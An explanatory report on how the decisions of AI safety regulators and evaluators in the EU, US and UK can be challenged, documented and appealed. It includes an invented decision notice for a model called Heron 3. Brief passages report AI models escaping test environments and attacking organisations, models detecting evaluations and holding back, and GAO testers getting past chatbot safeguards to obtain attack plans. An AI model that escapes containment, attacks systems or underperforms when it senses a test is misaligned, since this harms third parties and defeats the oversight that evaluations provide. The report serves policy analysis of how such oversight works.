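# How the decisions of an AI safety regulator or evaluator can be challenged and corrected

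## What a safety referee decides, and the ways it can be wrong

Governments and private testing groups now judge whether advanced AI systems are safe enough to release. A safety referee is any body whose verdict helps decide whether a developer may release an AI system or whether people may keep using it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them.

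A safety referee can hold back a model that would have done no harm, or approve one that will cause harm. Older fields of safety regulation, such as medicines, have ways to correct such mistakes, including written reasons for decisions, appeals and lawsuits. AI has some of these, but unevenly. A verdict is correctable if someone other than the referee can find that it is wrong and change the outcome in time to matter. A journalist who proves a verdict wrong but cannot change the outcome has not corrected it, and neither has a court that rules after the developer has replaced the model.

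### The referees at the end of 2026

The best-known referees differ most in what they can force a developer to do, and the European Commission's AI Office can force the most. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for when those fail. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. A panel of 60 independent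 scientists advises the office.

The American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models but cannot forbid them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a September order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explains that, for now, both terms cover the same technologies. CAISSI checks models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with all five major US developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It gets $10 million a year and has no permanent director. The Associated Press's *Staff at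 the US center for AI safety* reports that, according to two former officials, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than CAISSI, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director uses a classified benchmark of the models' hacking ability. Under a voluntary framework, developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with outside partners. The White House had finalized this framework but not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order rules out any licensing requirement and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

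British ministers set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023, without legislation. Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, but its access to models depends on the developers' goodwill. The institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release it thinks unsafe (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

Private evaluators have even less authority. The best known is METR, a California non-profit that tests how much frontier models can do on their own. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have praised independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that their companies can limit an evaluator's access or skip the evaluation.

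### Four levels of error

A safety verdict depends on four steps. A legislature or a minister decides what the referee examines, somebody sets a test and a threshold, a tester measures a particular model, and an official applies the threshold to the measurement. Mistakes can happen at any step, and mistakes at different steps need different corrections, so anyone who suspects a bad verdict has to start by finding where the mistake happened.

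A referee can be wrong because its measurement is faulty. For example, when an institute tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a bug in the test software might cut off every answer after 200 words. The model would then score low and pass. The remedy is to run the test again, preferably with someone else's software. Real cases are often subtler. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and adjusted their behaviour. Tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though they can show that it has one.

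A ruling is wrong when an official misapplies a sound rule to a sound measurement. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards before release if it completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks unaided. One model completes 38 unaided and 20 more with hints from the testers, but an official counts all 58 and blocks its release. An appeal can correct that decision without changing anything else.

An appeal cannot correct a wrong rule. Suppose a law requires review of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, making it nearly as dangerous. Officials who apply the threshold correctly will let this model and others like it be released without review. A court that upholds their decision will be right on the law, and its judgment may even seem to vindicate the referee. Only whoever sets the threshold can fix the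 problem.

Finally, the mandate may cover the wrong thing. Suppose a referee has authority only over models that companies sell, and a model that a company keeps for its own research gets out of its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers. The error is in the mandate rather than in any measurement, because no one was responsible for evaluating that model.

That last example is invented, but it resembles real events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic also reported that its Claude model had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Commission will not apply the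 rules during testing, but that they begin to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If that reading survives a challenge, the Commission can act on escapes only after they happen. The American order has a different gap. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not become a "covered" model, though CAISSI might still test it.

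### False alarms and missed dangers

A safety referee can raise a false alarm by judging a safe system dangerous, or miss a danger by judging a dangerous system safe or failing to examine it. Either error can occur at any of the four levels, but one is easier to discover than the other.

When a referee blocks a model, the developer knows the same day. It has its own test results to compare with the referee's, money for lawyers, and usually standing, the legal right to bring a challenge, which courts tend to grant only to people or companies that a decision harms in some recognised way. The people who would have gained from the model are scattered and may never hear that it was blocked, but the developer's interest is close enough to theirs that it will argue their case.

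When the referee misses a danger, the developer has the verdict it wanted. The people at risk don't know it, and often nobody could identify them in advance. The developer and the referee hold the evidence. Any harm may come much later and be hard to trace to a particular model, let alone a particular verdict. Hugging Face is an exception, an identifiable victim with the expertise to work out what happened to it, but it did so only after the break-in.

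Some people may know earlier. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of writing on who controls AI systems and who can revise decisions about them, describes several reasons their knowledge may not lead to action: trade secrecy blocks inspection, employees fear for their jobs, or a warning reaches somebody with no authority to act on it. Under those conditions, Tran writes, "apparent success may reflect systematic false negatives". A referee that receives no complaints about missed dangers may have missed none, or people may have no way to complain. In Britain, for example, Rost notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give the AI Security Institute early access to a model.

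The lopsidedness probably also changes how a referee behaves. If nearly every challenge comes from a developer that wants a looser verdict, officials learn that they are more likely to be sued for being strict than for being lenient. Nobody has measured this effect for AI referees, most of which are too new and too weak for anyone to have sued them. Still, the possible effect is a reason not to judge an appeals system by how well it treats the people who use it.

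### Why a verdict should be open to challenge

One argument for making a referee's verdicts contestable draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if whoever holds that power behaves well. Rost summarizes the test for freedom as a practical ability to "challenge, review, and override" the decisions that affect them. On this view, a referee that got every verdict right would still have too much power if nobody could contest its verdicts. The argument covers developers, whose products the referee can stop, and the public, who live with whatever the referee lets through.

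Rost applied that test to six existing arrangements and rated only the US regulation of AI medical devices as adequate. The other five were strained or failing. One of them is a simple statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing. It predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do, and defendants cannot inspect it or dispute its inputs. The problems therefore arise even without very capable AI. These are one analyst's ratings of six cases, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses.

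In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) asks for "a credible second look" at contested decisions. This requires a channel that people can find and use, an impartial reviewer with guaranteed access to the relevant material, short published deadlines, and remedies that change outcomes and sometimes the rules. Without these, Abiri warns, an appeal is only for show. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The board improved transparency at Meta, but its reliance on the company limited its independence and its access to data.

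Abiri, though, wants the public to accept authority as rightful, and people can accept a process even if it finds no errors. In a survey experiment in China that he cites, respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had the outward forms of legality, without independent courts behind them. Public confidence is therefore weak evidence that a referee's errors can be corrected.

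Tran proposes a standard called "authoritative corrigibility". In AI safety, corrigibility usually means that an AI system lets people correct it, but Tran applies the word to institutions. An institution meets the standard when people can file evidence, the evidence reaches a body with authority, and that body must give reasons that others can review and has the practical means to carry out a change. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the decision-makers fails the test. An authority that reconsiders a decision and keeps it can pass, provided that it records its reasons and can still revise the decision later. A reversal rate alone therefore doesn't show how well a route for challenging decisions works. A route with no reversals may be sound and rarely needed, and a reversal may owe more to a budget cut than to the evidence. Tran's account is a theory drawn from 72 references, and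 testing it would mean tracking individual complaints to see what changed.

### Five questions for any route of correction

Put together, these accounts come down to five questions that work for a court, a complaints desk or a second laboratory alike.

1. Who can start it? A route that only the developer can start will find false alarms and leave missed dangers where they are.
2. Who decides? A second look by the same officials under the same chief catches slips, but it leaves the referee judging itself. The decider also needs enough expertise to assess the model, or must have help from someone who does.
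3. What evidence do they see? The record is the evidence, tests and reasons on which a decision rests, kept so that a reviewer can examine them. A reviewer who gets only a summary is reviewing the summary. Even a full record has a limit here: if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, the file will be complete and wrong.
4. What can they change? Some reviewers can only advise, some can undo one ruling, and a few can rewrite the rule or the mandate. Power on paper may not be enough. Tran imagines a hospital committee that can order an AI system switched off but has no safe way to run the service without it.
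5. How fast? The useful comparison is with the time the model needs to do harm, or the time before its successor replaces it.

The Commission's response to the summer's escapes illustrates these questions. The inquiry began with the companies' own disclosures, so an escape that a company kept secret would not have started it. The Commission decides, with advice from its scientific panel, which met on 9 October. Its evidence so far is OpenAI's and Anthropic's written replies to its requests for information. Its powers go as far as a recall. The process is slow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings might open that month or slip to January, about half a year after OpenAI's disclosure.

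The main objection to more such routes is that each can also be used for delay. A developer can appeal against a recall to keep selling, a rival can file a complaint to hold up a competitor's safe product, and an official who would rather not decide can commission another review. Tran considers this friction productive if it adds knowledge relevant to the decision, protects someone's right to a hearing, or keeps open a practical way to change course later, and if those gains outweigh the time and money spent. Tran adds that a provider or sponsor should not be the only judge of whether they do.

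That test is easier to apply afterwards, but whoever designs a route for challenging a decision has to settle in advance what happens to the model during the review. If a block stays in force during an appeal, the delay hurts the developer and the people who would have used the model. If the appeal suspends the block, the people the model might hurt bear the risk. The right choice for a recall may be the wrong one for a complaint about a model already on sale, so the objection has to be answered separately for each route.

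## Writing decisions so that others can check them

An appeal judge, a second laboratory and a parliamentary committee all have to start from what the regulator or evaluator wrote down. Suppose a regulator blocks a model and tells the developer only that it does not meet the safety standard. The developer can't tell whether the test software miscounted, an official misread a good result, the threshold is too strict, or the regulator had no authority to examine the model, so it has to guess which correction to ask for. A judge can order the officials to explain their decision, but they will then be writing months later, for a court, knowing which points the developer has challenged.

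A one-word approval is worse than a one-word refusal because the developer has no reason to ask for an explanation. If the model later hurts somebody, investigators may never find out whether the testers missed the danger or didn't look for it. So a regulator or evaluator has to explain its approvals as fully as its refusals, though an understaffed office will be tempted not to.

### What belongs in the record

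A regulator or evaluator has to publish its criteria before it tests anything, because an official who picks the threshold after seeing the score can justify any verdict. Good criteria specify the ability being tested, the level that triggers a consequence, and what happens when a result is close to that level.

The decision should also include the test protocol and the raw results. The protocol should identify the exact version of the model, preferably by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It should also state what tools and how much time the model had, how many attempts it got, whether the developer's safeguards were on, and what help the testers gave. The raw results are the full transcripts, where readers can find errors that a score sheet doesn't show, such as a bug that cuts answers off in mid-sentence. A log of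 any hints shows which tasks the model solved without help.

The file should also state how uncertain the result is. Suppose the limit is 50% of hacking tasks, and a model passes because it solves 46 out of 100. Those tasks are a sample of what an attacker might try, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 56%, at 95% confidence. If the evaluator reports only "pass", readers can't see that the test didn't establish which side of the limit the model was on. The range accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks, so the file should also briefly discuss other sources of error, such as unskilled testers or a model that recognised the test and held back.

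The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a decent example this autumn of acknowledging the limits of an evaluation. Its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, got past the safeguards of all four, and obtained usable help with planning an attack from each in under 12 hours. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the platforms.

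Written reasons explain how the evaluator or regulator applied the rule to reach the result. The most useful paragraph is often the reply to the developer's best objection, because a reviewer can check it against the evidence. The file should also include any evaluator's dissent from the verdict and a list of what nobody examined. Many readers will assume that a verdict about hacking also covers biology unless the notice includes a warning that it doesn't.

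A regulator or evaluator should also write down, before anyone challenges a decision, what evidence would reverse it. This tells challengers what they need to show and makes it harder for officials to change the standard later. Officials may treat the list as complete and refuse kinds of evidence they hadn't thought of, so the notice should say that the listed evidence would be enough to reverse the decision, but that other evidence could be too.

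Finally, somebody has to keep all of this safe. Ordinary records management covers most of it, including a log of who opened the file and a copy that the referee can't alter. But developers update and retire AI models within months, and a second laboratory can't repeat a test on a model that no longer exists. The developer should therefore have to keep the version that the referee tested, and a reviewer can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same one.

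### The EU's rules for building a file

The most detailed public rules of this kind are European. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and conducts proceedings that can end in a fine.

An evaluation that needs access to a model starts with a decision listing the technical means, conditions and deadline for that access. The Commission can ask for as little access as an ordinary customer has or as much as the developer's own employees have, including the source code, the servers and the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves). It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. This protects the tests, since a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass. But it may also leave the Commission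 with the only account of the evaluation, and the regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep a log.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It usually has to choose them through an open call, although it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management or staff with a developer, has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, or has done earlier evaluations for the Commission. The developer may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can dismiss the expert because of an objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph of its own article.) Nobody else has a right to object. A civil-society group that thinks an expert is too friendly with the developer can write to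 the Commission, but this regulation does not require the Commission to answer.

Before it formally opens proceedings, the Commission can request documents, test a model and, in an emergency, keep the model off the market. After opening proceedings, it must send the developer its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of no more than 50 pages, with evidence in annexes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, though a developer with good reasons can ask for an extension before the deadline. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing.

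The developer can ask to see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get the rest of the file unredacted, through a "confidentiality ring" whose terms forbid them to show it to the developer. The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional cases if disclosure would harm its owner more than it would help the defence. The developer has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, so it may never learn if a panel member thought the evidence was weak.

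When a company claims that material is confidential, the Commission can set a deadline for the company to justify the claim for each document, supply a version without the confidential information, and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose something over the company's objection, it must give reasons and at least a week's notice.

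If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a decision, but it can reopen them later. The regulation lists several grounds for reopening, including a closing decision based on false or incomplete information, broken commitments, and a significant change in the risks the model poses. These grounds are a general version of the reversal conditions that a good notice should contain.

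The developer may have three weeks to answer, but the Commission's only deadline for reaching a conclusion is a limitation period of five years after the conduct ends. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total, or longer if the case goes to court. Ten years is therefore a sensible starting point for deciding how long to keep the file.

The EU file is a strong record when a developer faces a fine, because the developer learns what the Commission thinks, sees most of the evidence and can answer it. These safeguards protect against false alarms but do little about dangers the Commission misses. Outsiders get much less than the developer does, and the only complainants with a right to comment before the Commission closes a case are downstream providers, companies that build products on somebody else's model. If the Commission tests a model and finds nothing wrong,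 it need not open proceedings, so it never has to issue a closing decision. No article of the regulation requires it to write up that result, let alone publish it.

### The American framework that outsiders cannot read

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is public, but most of what officials do under it is not. The government has a 30-day window for access to a covered model before the developer shares it with outside "trusted partners". Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. Under the text in the Federal Register, agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how the government scored its model.

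The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that defence research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. These centres are independent of developers because they take no money from them. They are less independent of the NSA, because they are paid by the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

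Companies have seen the unpublished framework that governs this process, or at least a draft. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting on 4 August to go through it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

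The lawsuit has produced little information. In September the White House science office released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything blanked out except the names of two officials. On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records, including the framework itself, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported. The framework was still secret in early November.

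The refusal did come with an index describing each record, which American agencies must supply when they withhold documents in such a case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The record that covers its legal authority is a draft of the executive order, which the government withheld as privileged. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

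That detail bears on the critics' main charge, that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. Adam Conner makes this case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, citing a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which took them off the market. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner argues that OpenAI was free to refuse but had just seen Anthropic's models taken off the market.

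The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing counts against the critics' claim, but it limits only what officials can do under the section on frontier models. They can still use their powers under other laws, including export controls, so the disclaimer can be accurate even if the critics are right. Conner offers little evidence about motive, though. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to start small, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

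This arrangement is harder to correct than an open licence would be. An agency that refuses a licence has to issue a dated decision addressed to the company, usually with reasons. If a company instead agrees to a request it feels unable to refuse, it can't appeal against its own consent, and the public has no decision to criticize. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written in October, listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. That last point matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' goodwill for access.

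### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", and some of its reasons are good. A published test soon stops working because developers train on it, deliberately or by accident. Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI, kept the questions private for this reason, and its head of policy explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. If everyone knows that a model scoring 49% escapes review, a developer can trim its model to 49%, and a hacker who wants a capable, unexamined model knows where to look. Detailed results can amount to instructions for misuse. The files of a regulator or evaluator also contain information that companies would never hand over if they expected it to become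 public. For example, the government says it derived its lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists.

These reasons apply only to particular facts, but the government has withheld whole documents. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, sensibly argued in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, makes the same distinction. The government says it can't separate any releasable part of the records from the rest. That's hard to believe of the framework, because the executive order had already published its outline. But nobody outside the government can check, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the point.

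A regulator or evaluator can publish a useful report without revealing everything, as the GAO did. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* explains that the GAO left out its prompts and the attack recipes, and did not reveal which model received which scenario. It still outlined its method, had outside experts confirm that the plans would work, and included the companies' replies. Readers can judge how much weight the finding deserves, although they can't repeat the tests or tell which company has the worst problem. The 132 pages from the White House were also redacted, but readers could judge nothing from them. The difference is whether somebody has to justify each deletion, as companies may have to in Brussels.

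Reviewers with a security clearance can see everything, so they can catch errors that redaction hides, such as a bug in the test software. But the public has to trust their conclusions, so it matters who picks them. A reviewer appointed by the regulator or evaluator under review is a poor check on it. The EU's confidentiality ring does better because the developer chooses its own outside experts, but the EU offers no equivalent to people who fear that the Commission has been too lenient.

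Judges can also look at secret evidence in private. American courts can inspect withheld records in freedom-of-information cases, and some British cases go further, with a closed hearing in which a security-cleared lawyer argues for the excluded party. A judge can order disclosure, which a cleared reviewer usually can't. But a court can act only when somebody brings a case, and a judge who hears only one side's evidence about a hacking benchmark will find it difficult to disagree with the NSA.

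The simplest compromise is to publish late. The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. Once a developer has fixed a weakness, or a referee has retired a set of test questions, the reason for hiding them mostly goes away. Late publication won't help a developer whose model was held back in the meantime, but it lets outsiders see whether a referee keeps making the same mistake, and so discover a bad rule. It only works if the referee names the date in advance, because otherwise officials can postpone publication indefinitely. The trend in Washington may be towards less disclosure. If *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article in the minor outlet Value The Markets, is right, the National Cyber Director has told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

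A regulator or evaluator could sensibly publish its criteria, reasons and summary results immediately, give the whole file to a cleared reviewer it did not choose, and set a date for releasing the rest.

### A decision notice for an invented model

All of this can fit on one page, as in the notice below from a national referee about Heron 3, a model from Calder Labs. The referee, model and company are imaginary. The percentages in brackets are 95% ranges.

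| Part | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Decision | On 2 March 2027 we allowed Calder Labs to offer Heron 3 through its own servers, with its filter against hacking requests switched on. Calder may not publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filter. |
| Criteria | Cyber Standard 2, which we published on 12 January 2027. If the top of the range for a model's success rate reaches 50%, the developer must use safeguards and keep the weights private. |
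| Test | 9 to 20 February 2027. 200 hacking tasks that Calder had not seen, one attempt each, eight hours per task, filter off, no hints. The model's fingerprint begins 7c1e90b4. |
| Result | Heron 3 solved 92 tasks, or 46% (39% to 53%). |
| Reasons | The top of the range is above the limit. Calder objected that solutions to six of the solved tasks were already online. We dropped those six and got 86 out of 194, or 44% (38% to 51%), which leads to the same decision. One of our three assessors would have refused release. Annex C contains her reasons. |
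| What we don't know | In 11 transcripts Heron 3 remarked that it might be taking a test, so it may have held back. The range doesn't allow for that. We did not test for biological or chemical risks. |
| What would change the decision | We will lift the conditions if a new test on at least 200 fresh tasks gives a range wholly below 50%. We will suspend the approval within 48 hours if anyone shows us a reliable way past the filter. We will consider other evidence too. |
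| What we have withheld | The tasks, because developers could train models on them, and the design of Calder's filter, which is a trade secret. A security-cleared reviewer, whom the national audit office chose, has the full file. We will publish the tasks on 2 March 2029. |
| The file | The transcripts, our test software and our letters to and from Calder. The national archive will keep a sealed copy until 2037, and Calder must keep this version of Heron 3 for as long. |
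| Challenges | Calder may appeal until 30 March 2027. Anyone else may send evidence or a complaint to our registrar, who will reply in writing within 14 days. |

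## Appeals by the developer, from reconsideration to the courts

Calder Labs has until 30 March 2027 to appeal against the condition that it keep Heron 3's weights private. A developer in that position may be able to appeal to the officials who made the decision, to an appeal board if the legislature has set one up, and to a court. Judges are less willing than officials or expert boards to question the science, so a developer that thinks a test was bad has its best chance of succeeding before the case reaches court.

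### Asking the same officials again

A developer can ask for reconsideration with only a letter and some evidence. The officials who made the decision already know the file, and they can change any part of the decision or run the test again, which a court won't do. But they are judging their own work, and they may find it hard to back down once their chief has defended the decision in public. The US Food and Drug Administration tries to avoid this by letting a drug company take a scientific dispute to the next official up, who aims to answer within 30 days. That official works for the same agency but didn't make the decision.

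The EU's AI Act lets developers contest the classification of a model as posing "systemic risk". Developers of such models must do extra testing, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks, and Article 52 lets it argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business customers in the EU. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after such a designation, and again six months after any decision to keep it.

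A request for reassessment must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". This works for a model that newer ones have overtaken or that has lost its customers, but it works badly for a designation that was a mistake from the start. Suppose a developer learns seven months after the decision that a bug in the Commission's test software doubled its model's score. The article doesn't make clear whether an old error counts as a new reason if it was only discovered later. Even if the reasons are good and new, the Commission only has to take the request into account, and "may" then reassess the model.

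A developer has two months to ask a court to annul a Commission decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March, the developer must sue by 11 May but can't ask for reassessment until 1 September. It therefore has to decide whether to go to court before it can find out whether the Commission would change its mind. The six-month wait is a reasonable way to limit repeat requests, but the rule could easily make an exception for errors in the original evidence.

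### An appeal board with its own scientists

The AI Act created no appeal board for decisions about general-purpose models. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which can order companies to run safety tests on the substances they make or import, has had an appeal board since it began work. That board is probably the closest precedent for one that hears AI cases.

A chair and two other members hear each appeal, and together they must have legal and technical expertise. The agency's management board appoints them from a list that the European Commission proposes, and they may do no other work for the agency. A company has three months to appeal. The agency's executive director then has 30 days to correct the decision without a hearing. If that doesn't happen, the appeal board can send the case back or use any of the agency's powers, which lets it replace the decision with its own.

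The board also looks harder at the science than a court would. BASF Grenzach, a maker of the antibacterial chemical triclosan, lost an appeal over the tests that ECHA wanted and took the case to the EU's General Court. The court ruled in 2019 that the board can't just look for glaring errors, as judges do, because its members have the expertise to go further. The board has to examine whether the company's arguments show that the agency was wrong, but it doesn't have to redo the whole evaluation. In 2013, the board had already annulled an order for Honeywell to run a 90-day inhalation study of a refrigerant on rabbits, after examining whether the study would answer the agency's question.

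The board has generally received between a handful and two dozen new appeals a year, while the agency issues hundreds of decisions. Many cases end without a ruling because the agency changes its decision or the company withdraws. When the board does rule, it dismisses a good share of appeals, and companies that win often win only in part. It is hard to tell from these outcomes how many of the agency's decisions are wrong, because a withdrawal may mean that the company got what it wanted, or only that it decided the test would cost less than the legal fees. Contested cases often take more than a year, even with an expert board.

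An appeal to ECHA's board automatically suspends the decision, a rule that would be dangerous for an AI regulator to copy in full. Suspending an order to produce data does limited harm, though the public waits longer for the results. But if Calder's appeal suspended the ban on publishing Heron 3's weights, Calder could publish them the next day, and nobody could get them back. An AI appeals board could suspend orders for information by default and leave limits on release in place unless it decides otherwise.

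Staffing would be the other difficulty. ECHA can recruit toxicologists from universities and national agencies, but many of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model work for its developer, a competitor, or the body whose decision is under appeal.

### How far judges will question the science

The standard of review determines how much a court defers to the body whose decision it examines. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", a test that a wrong decision can still pass. In its 1983 *State Farm* ruling, about car safety rules, the Supreme Court said that an agency fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

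Courts defer most to agencies when they make scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment. No such storage site existed, so nobody could check the assumption. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent, saying that a court must be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". Most judgments about what an AI model might help an attacker do would seem to qualify. But the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why it accepted it, and an AI regulator that did not record the uncertainty would have a weaker claim to the same deference.

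American courts, by contrast, now decide for themselves what a statute means. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright* (2024). Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" conditions, but judges decide the limits of that discretion.

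The EU's General Court asks whether the Commission made a "manifest error of assessment". Its review can be strict, although the test sounds as lenient as the one in *Baltimore Gas*. In 2002 the court annulled the Commission's ban on a merger between Tetra Laval, a drinks-carton group, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles, because the evidence didn't support the Commission's predictions of how the merged company would behave. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld that judgment in 2005 and said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

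Under the AI Act, as in competition law, the EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, meaning that they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of what is right. A developer that appeals only against the amount therefore gets a closer review than one that appeals against the finding that its model is dangerous, but it also risks a larger fine.

British judges ask whether a decision was irrational, meaning that no reasonable body could have made it or that there was a serious gap in the reasoning. They defer more to the decision-maker on technical predictions. The Environment Agency used a statistical model to justify cutting one fisherman's salmon catch on the Severn estuary from hundreds a year to about 30. A High Court judge found the decision irrational. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2016, though the fisherman still won compensation on human-rights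 grounds. Developers do not yet have much to challenge in Britain, since the AI Security Institute has no power to block a model.

The kind of mistake matters a great deal, as Calder's case shows. Suppose Calder makes three complaints about the Heron 3 decision, each as a separate case. The percentages in brackets are again 95% ranges, and the limit applies to the top of the range.

| Calder's complaint | Expert board like ECHA's | US court | EU General Court | UK High Court |
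|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers gave hints on 15 of the 92 tasks that Heron 3 solved, though the notice denies it. Without those tasks the score is 77 out of 185, or 42% (35% to 49%), which is under the 50% limit. | Corrects the score and lifts the conditions. | Sets the decision aside, because the evidence contradicts the explanation. | Annuls the decision, because the evidence is inaccurate. | Quashes the decision, because the officials got an undisputed and important fact wrong. |
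| Too many of the 200 tasks involved an unusually easy kind of break-in. On 400 tasks that Calder chose, Heron 3 scored 41% (36% to 46%). The referee considered this and explained why it preferred its own tasks. | Compares the two sets and may side with Calder. | Upholds the decision. | Upholds the decision, unless the referee's tasks couldn't support its conclusion. | Upholds the decision. |
| The law allows conditions on "offering" a model, and publishing a file of weights isn't offering one. | Gives its own reading, which a court can overturn. | Decides for itself. Before 2024 it would have accepted any reasonable reading by the referee. | Decides for itself. | Decides for itself. |

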